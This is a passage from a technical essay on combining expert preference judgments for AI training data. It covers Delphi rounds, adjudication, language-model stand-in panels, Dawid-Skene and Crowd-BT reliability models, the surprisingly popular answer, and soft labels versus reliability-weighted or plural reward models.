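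Agreement within a panel is also weak evidence that another panel would agree. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) describes a study in which two groups of cybersecurity experts estimated how likely attackers with access to AI were to develop working malware. After two rounds, the groups' average estimates still differed by 16.6 percentage points.

An organiser can test whether rounds improve a panel's answers by running them on seed questions and comparing the pooled first answers with the pooled final ones. Suppose the rounds turn a wrong pooled answer into a right one on 16% of the seeds and do the reverse on 2%. About 70 seeds would then give an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Most panels will answer fewer seeds than that, but several panels in the same field could combine their results.

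### What makes people change their minds

If a summary contained only the group's average, Chen could learn that the others disagreed but not why. In the jar experiment, language models that saw only one another's estimates still improved on their first answers, but less than models that could talk. The best human evidence concerns persuasion rather than accuracy. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) reports that support for a position in a discussion predicted how the group's opinions later shifted, and that the link was stronger when people justified their statements well. Novel arguments had no such effect. This is mildly worrying because a panel often most needs to hear an argument that only one member knows.

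Groups are also bad at bringing such arguments out. *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups* (Bolger, Rowe and colleagues, 2023) reviews research showing that people in groups tend to discuss what everyone already knows and keep their unique information to themselves. They may also follow the most dominant member instead of the best informed, or leave the work to others. In Solomon Asch's experiments from the 1950s, some participants gave an obviously wrong answer about a simple stimulus after hearing the same answer from people who were secretly working for the experimenter.

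Deference makes a panel less accurate even when its most senior member is competent. If four of five equally good experts follow whoever speaks first, the panel is only as accurate as that one person, yet it will appear unanimous. Both methods therefore collect each expert's answer privately before anyone sees or hears what the others think.

Private answers given after a discussion are weaker protection against group influence. When the language models in Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues' second study rated 100 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, discussion brought their ratings closer to the human reviewers' verdicts. But for 82 of the papers, the private ratings afterwards exactly matched the value the group had agreed on. People may hold to their own views more than the models did, but their final answers aren't independent either. Organisers should therefore apply formulas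 that assume independence to the first answers.

Requiring judges to agree seems to reduce accuracy. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), panels of AI judges read a debate, judged it individually, and then deliberated. Accuracy fell from 49% to 44% when they had to agree, but stayed about the same when they did not (51% before deliberation and 50% after). A vote on the separate judgments was more accurate than the forced consensus. As the title indicates, people and these models responded differently to debate, so the size of the loss may differ for human experts.

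Group size is unlikely to be a major concern. Bolger and colleagues found that it affected how often forecasters changed their opinions, but not how much the changes improved their forecasts. Belton, Wright and colleagues (2023) saw no sign that exchanging reasons overloaded or discouraged anyone in Delphi groups of up to 19 people, and a specialised field will rarely supply that many experts.

### Engineers, psychiatrists and adjudicators

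Software engineers have used Delphi for a task that resembles preference labelling. Arvan, De Silva and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Code Comprehension Proxies*, asked five professional engineers to rank eight short pieces of Java code from easiest to hardest to understand. Ranking eight pieces gives 28 pairwise comparisons, and, as with many preference labels, there is no answer key.

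In the first round, each engineer described what every piece of code did and how hard it was to follow before ranking anything. The researchers then listed every conflict between the rankings, with the reasons on both sides, and the engineers ranked the code again. In the third round, the engineers argued over the remaining conflicts in an anonymous online forum, where a moderator organised the discussion but did not comment on the content.

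| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons on which all five agreed | 13 | 17 | 21 |
| Comparisons on which some engineers chose opposite orders | 13 | 10 | 4 |
| Overall agreement between rankings (1 is perfect) | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.93 |

In the remaining comparisons, some engineers declared a tie and the rest agreed on an order. The published final rankings contain five conflicts, not four, but this hardly changes the result. Two of the five exist only because one engineer found the third piece of code easier than everyone else did. The researchers encouraged consensus but didn't require it, so this engineer could keep the minority view.

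The study shows that rounds can bring experts closer to agreement on a question of quality, but not that the final ranking is better than the first. The researchers treated the final ranking as the truth and used it to evaluate 14 other measures of difficulty, which they collected from 44 students. The best match was the time students took to work out the code's output. This gives the ranking some outside support, since slow answers are a plausible sign of difficult code. But with 14 measures and only eight pieces of code, one good match could be partly luck. Comparing the students' times with the engineers' first-round rankings as well would have shown whether the discussion moved the ranking closer to those times or further away.

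Discussion before rating differs from revising ratings afterwards. The three psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues still agreed poorly after their 90-minute practice session, but they never saw one another's ratings of the actual responses, so the study did not test Delphi rounds.

Other mental health researchers have achieved much better agreement by changing the task or the amount of training. *VERA-MH* (2026) reports chance-corrected agreement of 0.77 between clinicians who used a rubric with a narrow set of questions to rate the safety of simulated conversations. For *ADAPTS* (2026), the clinicians who interviewed patients about their symptoms trained on standard scales until they reached an intraclass correlation of at least 0.8, then attended weekly checks to keep their standards from drifting. Both cases suggest that a narrow, well-defined question is easier to agree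 on than "how good are this response's boundaries?" Narrowing the question has a drawback if it removes the part on which experts had different views.

The symptom interview study also used adjudication, in which another expert settles disputed cases. A clinician with 13 years of experience in reviewing ratings re-rated the recordings with large discrepancies, without knowing the earlier scores. For preference labels, adjudication saves a good deal of work. Suppose two experts are each right 82% of the time, with independent errors, and so agree on 70% of pairs. If a third expert of the same quality decides the other 30%, the labels are right 91% of the time. A majority vote of three is equally accurate, but adjudication takes an average of 2.3 readings per pair instead of 3.

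The adjudicator should read blind, because one who knows how a respected colleague voted may side with that colleague. But a blind adjudicator can miss the wrong dose that only one of the first two experts noted. One compromise is for the adjudicator to judge the pair blind, then read the earlier reasons without names and revise. Adjudication also leaves mistakes that both experts made. These affect only 3% of pairs in the example, but the share will be higher if the experts share a bias, so the adjudicator should also see some undisputed pairs.

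### Replacing the experts with language models

A conventional three-round Delphi study can take three or four months, so several groups have tried running the procedure with language models. In Lorenz and Fritz's version, one model plays five experts with different backgrounds, such as a malware analyst and a compliance officer, and writes the anonymous summary between rounds.

To test accuracy, the researchers hid one AI agent's success rate on a set of cybersecurity tasks and had the panel estimate it from other agents' results. With GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.1 playing the experts, the estimates correlated with the true rates at 0.91 to 0.98. They were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the other results. Most of this accuracy disappeared when they removed the names of the agents and benchmarks, so the estimates relied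 on the models' existing knowledge of the agents.

These results are good for estimating a quantity, but they don't test Delphi rounds, because each panel answered only once. When the researchers ran two rounds, on estimates of ransomware risk, the summary between rounds mostly produced agreement. The five experts played by one model differed by 2.4 percentage points before the summary and 0.5 after. The same expert played by two different models differed by 4.8 points before and 4.4 after. An organiser who saw only the five nearly identical final answers would badly underestimate the uncertainty. Lorenz and Fritz recommend looking instead at the spread in the first round and the differences between models.

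He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, tested whether models could stand in for a discussion between experts. Two education experts had separately sorted 825 messages from tutors into categories such as "giving a hint", then discussed the 336 messages they disagreed on until they reached consensus. For each of those 336, the researchers gave two copies of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, the experts' original labels and had the copies debate for up to ten rounds.

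The debates ended with the experts' agreed label in 52.1% of cases. The figure was 47.6% when each copy also received a description of its expert drawn from that person's doctoral thesis. If the experts always settled on one of their two original labels, tossing a coin would match them half the time. Excluding debates that never reached a decision raises the figures to only 59% and 53%. A newer model might do better, but part of the difficulty would remain because the experts were also deciding what the categories should mean and rewriting their instructions as they went. A model can't infer such a decision from the two starting labels if the experts could reasonably have gone either way.

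Simulated groups also agree too readily. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, recreated 100 group discussions of a logic puzzle, giving each simulated member a real participant's pre-discussion answer. In the comparisons where human and model participation matched most closely, the simulated groups reached full agreement 34 to 44 percentage points more often than the real ones. Agreement in the simulated groups did not indicate whether their answers were right. About a fifth of the real participants never posted anything, while the simulated ones almost always did. In a human panel, the private final estimate is the only way to learn what silent members think.

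Speed and Metwally give a model a smaller role. Gemini 2.5 Pro summarises published evidence and answers as one more respondent, while senior specialists supply the judgment. The model reproduced 95% of the conclusions of six published expert panels and guidelines. They restricted it to evidence that was public before each one appeared, but the conclusions may already have been in its training data, so the 95% probably overstates its ability. In a later study of strength training, the model differed from the specialists on four of 159 items, and all four depended on context missing from the literature.

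For preference labels, a model could do useful clerical work between rounds, such as grouping similar reasons and checking whether a cited guideline exists. It should not vote if the labels are meant to teach a model something new.

### Deciding when to stop and recording what remains

Rounds are most useful when someone on the panel has a fact that the others can check. They can also expose a misread question, but only if at least one person read it correctly and says so. In the ransomware study, the briefing listed the share of victims who pay a ransom, 30%, and the average amount among those who pay, $550,000. One question asked about the second figure, but four of the five simulated experts in each panel started from the product of the two, about $165,000. Two rounds did not correct the mistake, because the majority had made it and the summary repeated it. Lorenz and Fritz found it by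 reading the written reasons, and rewording the question fixed most of the problem. An organiser should therefore read the first-round reasons before sending anything back to the panel.

When experts' reasons show that they agree on the facts but differ over priorities, another round can only do harm. Baker might move to 60% out of politeness or fatigue. The label would then look more certain, and the developer would no longer know that a competent physician objects to raising abortion with worried patients. As a safeguard, the organiser can ask anyone who changes an answer to name the fact or argument that persuaded them. If Baker moves and cannot name one, the organiser should keep the earlier answer on file and treat the new one with suspicion.

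Speed and Metwally criticise the common practice of declaring consensus once 70% or 80% of a panel agree, because it suppresses dissent and ignores the reasons behind the votes. They sort results into four categories instead, and these adapt easily to comparisons:

| Category | Definition | Example with two answers |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | At least 75% agree, for clearly shared reasons | Nine of ten physicians prefer A because B gets the dose wrong |
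| Conditional | Ratings vary, but shared reasons specify when each view applies | A is better if the patient is pregnant, and B if she is not |
| Operational | 67–74% lean the same way, and the others have only minor reservations | Seven of ten prefer A, and the others find B slightly clearer |
| Divergent | The experts cannot reconcile their scores or their reasons | Adams and Baker accept different trade-offs |

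After the second round, two of the three physicians prefer Llama's answer. That share alone would almost qualify the comparison as "operational", but Baker's objection is more than a minor reservation, so the comparison belongs under "divergent". The facilitator decides this from the written reasons and can be wrong, so a second person should independently sort a sample of the comparisons.

For each comparison, the organiser should keep every expert's first and last probability, the reason for any change, and a note on whether the remaining disagreement concerns facts or priorities. The experts in He and colleagues' project sensibly set aside cases they could not settle and came back to them when later cases had made the instructions clearer. But once they had agreed on a label, they never reopened it, even if the instructions later changed. A panel that labels comparisons over several months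 should recheck some of its early agreements as well as its early disputes.

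## Estimating reliability when no answers are known

An organiser who has no seed questions can still compare the experts with one another. This takes at least three experts, because agreement between two cannot show which of them is better. If Dr Diaz often agrees with both Dr Evans and Dr Fox, while Evans and Fox agree less often with each other, the simplest explanation is that Diaz is the most accurate.

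This reasoning can produce actual accuracies. Suppose that one answer in each pair really is better and that the experts' errors are independent. Let b be twice an expert's accuracy minus 1, so that b is 0 for someone who guesses and 1 for someone who is never wrong. For any two experts,

2 × agreement − 1 = b1 × b2

Three experts form three pairs, and the pairs' agreement rates are just enough to solve for each expert's accuracy. Researchers have tested such methods against known answers using quiz questions, skin diagnoses, crowdworkers' comparisons of photographs and texts, and AI judges, but none of these tests used experts' preference labels.

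### The Dawid-Skene model

The standard method comes from Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, who wanted to estimate the errors in patients' records when nobody knew the true responses. It has four steps:

1. Guess the right answer to each item, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct and calculate each rater's error rates.
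3. Use the error rates to recalculate the probability of each answer, which gives accurate raters more influence.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose Diaz, Evans and Fox compare ten pairs of answers. All three agree on five pairs. Evans is outvoted on two pairs, Fox on another two, and Diaz on one. Diaz therefore matches the majority on nine pairs, and Evans and Fox on eight each.

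On the pair where Diaz disagrees with Evans and Fox, Diaz's accuracy of 90% gives odds of 9 to 1 for Diaz's choice. Evans and Fox are each 80% accurate, which gives combined odds of 4 × 4, or 16 to 1, for the other answer. The majority's answer is therefore right with probability 16/25, or 64%, and Diaz's with probability 36%. In the next pass, Diaz gets 0.36 of a point for that pair instead of zero, and Evans and Fox each get 0.64 instead of 1.

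| Pass | Diaz's accuracy | Evans's and Fox's accuracy | Chance that Diaz's lone choice is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 80% | 36% |
| 2 | 89% | 76% | 45% |
| 3 | 90% | 75% | 49% |
| 4 | 90% | 74% | 52% |
| Final | 95% | 72% | 72% |

The method eventually overrules the majority. Evans and Fox agree with each other on only six pairs, but each agrees with Diaz on seven, and the formula above gives the same accuracies. The table also shows why Dawid and Skene called the procedure "slow but sure".

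Ten pairs are far too few to trust this result. If Diaz had also dissented on one of the unanimous pairs, the estimate for all three experts would have been 72%, and the procedure would have kept the majority's answers. If Diaz had never dissented, the estimate for Diaz would have been 100%, and no number of colleagues could have outvoted Diaz on any pair. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* reports that this procedure often produces estimates of exactly 0 or 1, and that they appear even in Dawid and Skene's own paper. It recommends Bayesian fitting instead, which pulls extreme estimates towards more plausible values, much like the shrinkage used for seed scores.

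Agreement between experts also can't show whether they are usually right or usually wrong. Accuracies of 5%, 28% and 28% would explain these votes exactly as well as 95%, 72% and 72%. Starting the estimate from the majority vote leads to the higher accuracies, which is reasonable only if most of the panel is better than chance.

The full model gives each rater a separate error rate for each true answer. This suits diagnosis, where a pathologist may rarely miss a cancer but often report one that isn't there. For preference labels, one accuracy figure per rater is usually enough if the organiser randomises which answer is called A. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applies the full model to preference labels with three options (A, B or a tie), then uses the estimates to guide training. This version can therefore detect a rater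 who calls ties to avoid committing.

They also argue that the method is fair to raters who receive more ambiguous pairs, but this is doubtful because the model has no term for a pair's difficulty. A rater who always picks the likelier answer scores about 0.95 points on a clear pair and 0.6 on an ambiguous one. An adjudicator who sees only disputed pairs could therefore look like the least reliable member of the panel.

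### Adding reliability to the Bradley-Terry formula

Dawid and Skene's model treats each pair of answers as a separate question. When the same answers appear in several pairs, the organiser can check a rater's choice on one pair against the results for the others. If most raters prefer A to B and B to C, a rater who prefers C to A is probably mistaken, even if nobody else compared A and C.

Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, built this into a method called Crowd-BT. It mixes the Bradley-Terry probability with its reverse:

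P(rater picks A) = η × P(A beats B) + (1 − η) × P(B beats A)

Here η is the probability that the rater reports the true preference instead of reversing it. Suppose the scores give A a 73% chance of winning. A rater with an η of 0.9 picks A 68% of the time. At 0.5, the rater picks A half the time whatever the scores are, so that rater's choices have no effect on the estimated scores. At 0, the rater picks A only 27% of the time, and each choice counts as evidence for the other option.

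Chen and colleagues alternate between fitting the scores and fitting the values of η, starting with every η at 1. This starting point assumes that most raters are good, as does a first guess by majority vote. When that assumption is doubtful, they suggest using a few pairs with known answers to set the starting values.

In Crowd-BT, a poor rater reverses obvious preferences as often as close ones. That describes careless clicking better than it describes a specialist's mistakes. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, instead multiply the score gap by the rater's competence, so that a weaker rater errs mostly on close pairs. They compared both versions with the plain formula on two sets of crowdworkers' judgments, measuring how often each put two items in the right order:

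| Task | Plain Bradley-Terry | Crowd-BT | Competence multiplies the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which passage is harder to read | 68.0% | 70.0% | 69.6% |
| Which face is older | 79.0% | 79.2% | 79.2% |

The gain on faces may be tiny because the dataset's creators had already removed raters who failed obvious comparisons. A panel of vetted specialists would leave just as little to correct. The reliability methods helped much more when Shejole and colleagues added simulated spammers, who made up as much as 44% of all raters.

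Crowd-BT would have little data for most preference labels. Each passage appeared in about 50 comparisons, but a developer may use each answer in only one pair, shown to one or two experts.

### Checking for a single set of answers

All these methods assume the experts are trying to report the same underlying preference. Cultural consensus theory, which Kimball Romney, Susan Weller and William Batchelder introduced in 1986, includes a test of that assumption. They developed the theory for anthropologists who wanted to learn what a community believes without knowing the "correct" answers in advance.

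For yes-or-no questions, the model defines a person's competence as the share of the answers they know, and assumes that they guess the rest. Competence is the same quantity as b above, so a person with a competence of 0.8 gives the group's answer 90% of the time. The model defines the right answer as the one the group shares. The shared answer may be all an organiser can hope to learn about tone or bedside manner, but a profession can also share a false belief about a drug.

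Before estimating competence, the researcher uses factor analysis to compare how much of the agreement is explained by the strongest shared pattern and by the second strongest. A common guideline is a ratio of at least 3 to 1. Suppose six psychiatrists belong to two schools of three. Members of the same school agree on 90% of pairs, and members of different schools agree on 55%. The ratio is below 1.5, so the organiser should keep the schools' answers separate instead of rating one school as unreliable.

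The test needs more than three experts, because with only three, a single standard can usually fit their pairwise agreement rates perfectly. It also needs answers that each person gave alone, such as those from the first Delphi round. By one conservative calculation, the minimum is 29 people if their average competence is 0.5, which is more than many specialised fields can supply.

### When most of the panel shares a mistake

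Suppose five cardiologists compare 100 pairs of answers. In 30 pairs, one answer follows the old version of a guideline that changed last year. Four of the cardiologists know only the old version and always choose that answer. The fifth has read the update and always chooses the other. On the remaining 70 pairs, each cardiologist is right 90% of the time, with independent errors.

| | True accuracy | Choices that match the majority |
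|---|---|---|
| Each of the four | 63% | 93% |
| The fifth | 93% | 63% |

Ranking the experts by how often they match the majority exactly reverses their true order of reliability. Further passes don't correct this, because the four experts' apparent accuracy of 93% produces odds of nearly 20,000 to 1 in favor of the wrong answer on every guideline pair. The consensus test doesn't reveal the error either, because one shared pattern explains the agreement rates perfectly if the fifth cardiologist has low competence, so that is how the fifth cardiologist appears.

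The calculation fails because it assumes that errors are independent given the true answer. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls this the model's key assumption and acknowledges that it simplifies reality.

A few seed questions can expose the problem if their answers come from outside the panel. If the organiser draws ten seeds from the same mix of cases, there is a 97% chance that at least one involves the new guideline, and all four cardiologists will get it wrong. If they really were 93% accurate with independent errors, all four would miss the same seed only about once in 40,000 seeds, so even one such miss is strong evidence of a shared mistake. A rarer problem is harder to catch. If the guideline affected only 3% of pairs, ten seeds would have a 26% chance of including an affected pair.

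The organiser should keep the seed results separate at first. If the ten known answers went into the Dawid-Skene calculation with the other 90 pairs, the agreement on the 90 would outweigh them, and the four would still come out at about 90% and the fifth at 66%.

If the weights were based only on seeds, and there were enough seeds to estimate each cardiologist's true accuracy, the fifth cardiologist could outvote the other four together, and the panel's accuracy would rise from 69% to 93%. Telling everyone about the new guideline would raise it to 99%, because all five could then contribute on every pair.

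In tests on AI judges, Li found that Dawid-Skene weights performed about as well as weights from known answers, as long as known answers were also used to correct the pooled probabilities afterwards. That correction can make a panel less confident overall, but it could not reverse the cardiologists' choices on the guideline pairs alone.

### The surprisingly popular answer

The fifth cardiologist may also know that most colleagues haven't read the update. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) use this kind of knowledge in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*. They ask each person for an answer and a prediction of how others will answer, then select the answer that gets more votes than people predicted on average.

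Their main example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because it is a large and famous city, and expect almost everyone to agree. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, and expect to be outnumbered. Suppose 60% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were not the capital and 90% if it were. People who understand this but are unsure of the answer will predict that between 60% and 90% say yes. Only 60% actually do, which is lower than predicted, so "no" is the surprisingly popular answer, and it is correct.

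The share of votes alone cannot show which answer is right. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) explains that the organiser also needs to know how people would have voted if the other answer were true. Prelec and colleagues show that knowing voters' confidence is not enough either, by constructing two questions with the same votes and confidence but opposite right answers.

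Across 490 questions, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. The reduction was 48% on state capitals but only 14% on general-knowledge questions, where people mostly predicted a nearly even split. Two of the studies used professionals:

- **Dermatologists.** Twenty-five dermatologists, with an average of 10.5 years' experience, judged images of skin lesions as benign or malignant. Biopsies supplied the answers. The rule achieved a higher kappa with the truth than majority voting or either method based on confidence.
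- **Art professionals.** Twenty people, mostly gallery managers, estimated the prices of 90 artworks. Shown a piece worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of placing it above $30,000, but a majority did so only 10% of the time. They all knew that expensive works are rare, and the vote counted that shared knowledge once for each person. The rule lowered the share of votes needed for a high price from 50% to about 25%, which removed the bias.

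These studies had limited power to measure the size of the benefit. In Prelec and colleagues' simulations, a study with 50 questions and 30 people would detect the rule's advantage only 40% of the time.

On a guideline pair, suppose the four cardiologists who choose the outdated answer each expect 95% of the panel to choose it, and the fifth, who has read the update, expects 80%. The average prediction is 92% and the actual share is 80%, so the rule correctly selects the other answer. But if the fifth assumes that colleagues have also read the update and expects only 10% to choose the outdated answer, the average prediction falls to 78%. The outdated answer is now more common than predicted, so the rule selects it. The rule therefore works only if the experts in the minority know that most of the panel disagrees with them.

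With five people, each vote moves an answer's actual share by 20 points, and one dishonest prediction can move the average prediction by nearly as much. The rule also can't overturn a unanimous mistake, because an answer's predicted share can't exceed an actual share of 100%. Nor is the rule justified when people differ in values. If 30% of psychiatrists prefer firm limits and everyone expects 20% to do so, firm limits are more popular than expected, but that doesn't make them better.

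### Too few labels to learn from

Many preference datasets have two or three labels per pair, spread over several raters. Suppose ten experts label 200 pairs, with two experts on each. Every expert labels 40 pairs, but two experts have only four or five pairs in common on average, far too few to estimate their agreement.

Pooling each expert's agreement with all partners helps less than it might seem. If the partners are 75% accurate, an expert who is right 80% of the time will agree with them on 65% of pairs, and one who is right 70% of the time will agree on 60%. A 10-point difference in accuracy becomes a 5-point difference in agreement, while chance typically moves an agreement rate based on 40 pairs by about 8 points. The organiser needs about five times as many ordinary pairs as seed questions to compare two experts equally well.

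Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, measured the effect of small samples on panels of five AI judges that rated single outputs. The figures are rank correlations with human ratings, averaged over 100 random panels:

| Material | Plain average, 50 items | Dawid-Skene, 50 items | Plain average, all items | Dawid-Skene, all items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries (1,600 items) | 0.518 | 0.514 | 0.543 | 0.561 |
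| Chat responses (360 items) | 0.715 | 0.702 | 0.703 | 0.717 |
| Translations (19,725 items) | 0.441 | 0.420 | 0.434 | 0.438 |

Dawid-Skene did worse than the plain average on all three benchmarks with 50 items, but better on all of them with every item. On a five-point scale, it estimates 20 probabilities for each judge, so 50 items provide only a few observations per probability. A choice between A and B requires only two probabilities per judge, which makes the model easier to fit, although each choice carries less information than a rating.

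Ahn's own method, AGORA, needs fewer estimates because it uses the order of the rating scale. It beat the plain average on every benchmark at both sizes, by 0.005 to 0.027. Ahn also shows that when the judges differ only slightly, halving their differences roughly quadruples the number of items needed to beat the average. A panel of similarly qualified specialists would therefore need much more data than a mix of strong and weak AI models.

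On some of the small samples, dropping the judge who agreed least with the others and averaging the rest did nearly as well as AGORA, which is much more complex. This simpler rule scored 0.538 on summaries, compared with AGORA's 0.545, and 0.452 on translations, compared with 0.450. But on the panel of cardiologists, it would drop the only one who had read the new guideline.

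## Turning pooled judgments into training labels

Suppose ten cardiologists compare answers A and B, and seven prefer A. The organiser can record A as the winner and discard the other three votes, or keep the split as a soft label of 0.7. The organiser can also record A as the winner but give the pair less weight in training, or train several reward models that disagree in the same proportions as the cardiologists.

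### What a 70/30 split does to the scores

Let d be A's score minus B's, and let σ(d) be A's chance of winning under the Bradley-Terry formula. Training adjusts the scores to make a quantity called the loss as small as possible. For this pair, the losses are:

majority winner: −ln σ(d)

soft label: −0.7 ln σ(d) − 0.3 ln(1 − σ(d))

weighted winner: −w ln σ(d), where w is the pair's weight

The loss for the majority winner keeps falling as d grows, so this pair alone would push the scores apart without limit. The soft-label loss is smallest when σ(d) is 0.7, which means a score difference of 0.85. As *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains, minimising this loss brings the reward model's predicted win probability into line with the human win rate. A weight below 1 makes the push towards A gentler but doesn't add a stopping point. With a weight of 0.56, the push on d at different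 stages of training is:

| Current score difference | Majority winner | Soft label | Weighted winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.50 | +0.20 | +0.28 |
| 0.85 | +0.30 | 0 | +0.17 |
| 2 | +0.12 | −0.18 | +0.07 |

In practice the difference stays finite because training ends and each pair shares the reward model's parameters with thousands of others. Suppose experts split 70/30 on many similar pairs. If the organiser records one expert's choice per pair, the fitted difference is 0.85. Recording the majority choice of three experts raises it to 1.29, and the majority choice of five raises it to 1.64, even though the experts are just as divided.

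Whether the larger difference is a mistake depends on what the experts disagree about. If one answer contains a wrong dose, and each of ten cardiologists is right 70% of the time with independent errors, a seven-to-three vote for A means A is better with 97% probability. The score difference should then be 3.4. If the cardiologists disagree about how blunt to be with a patient, 70% is the share who prefer A. An organiser therefore has to decide whether a soft label records the probability that A is better or the share of experts who prefer it.

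Pooling also requires a rule for ties. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) counts a tie in the MultiPref dataset as half a vote for each answer. Two votes for A, one for B and one tie give A a soft label of 0.625. Dropping the tie would give 0.67.

### Weighting labels by reliability

Huang and colleagues, who applied the Dawid-Skene procedure to preference labels, built it into a training method called Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization. The method drops pairs that the procedure classes as ties, then weights the rest by how far the reliable raters agree:

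w = ½ × (tanh((1 − H) / λ) + 1)

H measures disagreement in the reliability-weighted vote, from 0 for a unanimous vote to 1 for an even split. The constant λ sets how sharply the weight changes with H. If λ is 1 and the ten cardiologists are equally reliable, the 70/30 pair gets a weight of 0.56, compared with 0.88 for a unanimous pair and 0.50 for an even split.

The researchers trained two language models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They added their method, reliability weighting, to three existing ways of training on preferences and compared scores on two general chat benchmarks. Scores rose in 32 of 36 comparisons, 15 of them significantly. The largest gains came where ordinary training had failed. Training Llama on HelpSteer2 with SimPO, one of the three existing methods, lowered its win rate from 31.6% to 12.3%. With reliability weighting, the win rate was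 25.6%, still below its level before any preference training.

A more typical result comes from training Llama on MultiPref with direct preference optimisation. The win rates below are against GPT-4, corrected for answer length:

| Training method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary majority labels | 35.6% |
| Loss weights only | 35.8% |
| Reliability-based labels only | 37.5% |
| Both | 38.3% |

Most of the gain came from choosing the labels differently, and the weights alone added little. Using 1 − H directly as the weight, which would give the 70/30 pair a weight of 0.12, eliminated the gain. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the unscaled weights being so small that they weakened training overall.

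Some of the gain from relabelling may come from discarding difficult pairs. The method classed 29% of MultiPref pairs as ties, compared with 12% under a simple vote. Removing the pairs on which raters reported the least confidence helped less, with a win rate of 36.1%. A comparison with a random subset of the same size would also be useful. *RA-DPO* (2026), which filters training pairs by rater agreement to detect sexist text, made such comparisons and found that carefully chosen subsets rarely beat random ones.

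*RE-PO* (2025) also estimates a reliability for each rater and reports similar gains on MultiPref. Llama-3-8B's length-corrected win rate rose from 36.7% to 41.1%, and Mistral-7B's from 28.8% to 31.8%.

Little public data is available for repeating these tests. Few preference datasets have several labels per pair, and fewer identify the raters. HelpSteer2 doesn't, so Huang and colleagues treated all labels in the same position as if they came from one rater. MultiPref identifies its raters and has labels from two crowdworkers and two domain experts for each pair. But both studies trained on the two groups' votes together, so the gains are weak evidence of how well a panel made up only of experts would work.

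Reliability weighting also has the weaknesses of judging experts by their agreement. Only one of the five cardiologists had read the new guideline. On a pair where the guideline matters, counting everyone equally gives the wrong answer a weight of 0.64, and estimating reliability from agreement raises it to about 0.69.

### Training on the split itself

An organiser can train on a split vote even if the software accepts only a single winner per pair. Each time training reaches the 70/30 pair, the software draws one of the ten votes at random and treats that vote's choice as the winner. This pushes d up by 1 − σ(d) with probability 0.7 and down by σ(d) with probability 0.3. The average push is 0.7 − σ(d), the same as with a soft label.

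*Same Target, Different Basins* (Gheibi and Ghazizadeh, 2026) compared these approaches on pictures of objects that many people had labelled. With all the votes available, drawing votes and using soft labels worked equally well. Models trained on majority labels identified the object almost as often (85.7% correct, against 86.9% for soft labels), but their probabilities were much worse, with an average calibration error of 7.0% instead of 1.9%. With only five votes per picture, drawing votes did slightly better than soft labels in all five runs. A share based on five votes is a rough estimate, and training on it as a fixed target may encourage the model to copy the estimate's error.

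The clearest comparison using a language model comes from Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*. They asked 1,095 members of the public in the United States and Germany to rate responses on gender-related topics. They then trained seven models on the toxicity ratings, handling disagreement in five ways:

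| Ratings used in training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| All ratings | −0.242 |
| Average rating | −0.229 |
| Majority rating | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Only unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

Keeping all the ratings produced about three times as many training examples as taking the majority rating, which may explain part of its advantage. Averaging also did much better than the majority, without producing more examples. The poor result for unanimous ratings may be due more to a shortage of examples, because raters agreed completely on only about 15% of responses. Members of the public rated responses one at a time, and GPT-4o-mini measured the toxicity, so the results may not carry over to experts' comparisons.

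### Separate reward models

A soft label preserves disagreement in the reward model's scores, but the language model may still learn to give only the majority's answer. In theory, if the language model starts out equally likely to write A or B, its odds of writing A rather than B after training are exp(d / τ), where d is A's score minus B's and τ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. With a score difference of about 0.85 and a τ of 1, the odds are 7 to 3. With a τ of 0.1, they are about 4,800 to 1.

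*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) proposes training several reward models, each of which could be used to train a separate language model. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses A and B, the weighted share of reward models that score A higher equals the share of people who prefer A. On the 70/30 pair, reward models with 70% of the weight would score A higher.

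A small set can come close to this. If its reward models copy the preferences of k people chosen at random, the share of those people who prefer A differs from the true share by an average squared error of at most 1/(4k), so five models can bring the error down to 0.05. Finding a perfect set is computationally intractable in general, so the researchers add models one at a time. They train the first on the vote shares and each later one on the errors that remain, and readjust the weights.

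The researchers tested this on three datasets of human judgments and one of AI judgments. Two to four reward models matched the vote shares better than any single reward model that treats each preference as all or nothing. Such a model has a squared error of at least 0.09 on the 70/30 pair. But it is a weak baseline, because a single reward model trained on soft labels could predict 70% exactly. The advantage of using several reward models should appear in language models trained on them, but the researchers only used the reward models to select from 100 ready-made answers. The selected answers differed in tone and emphasis.

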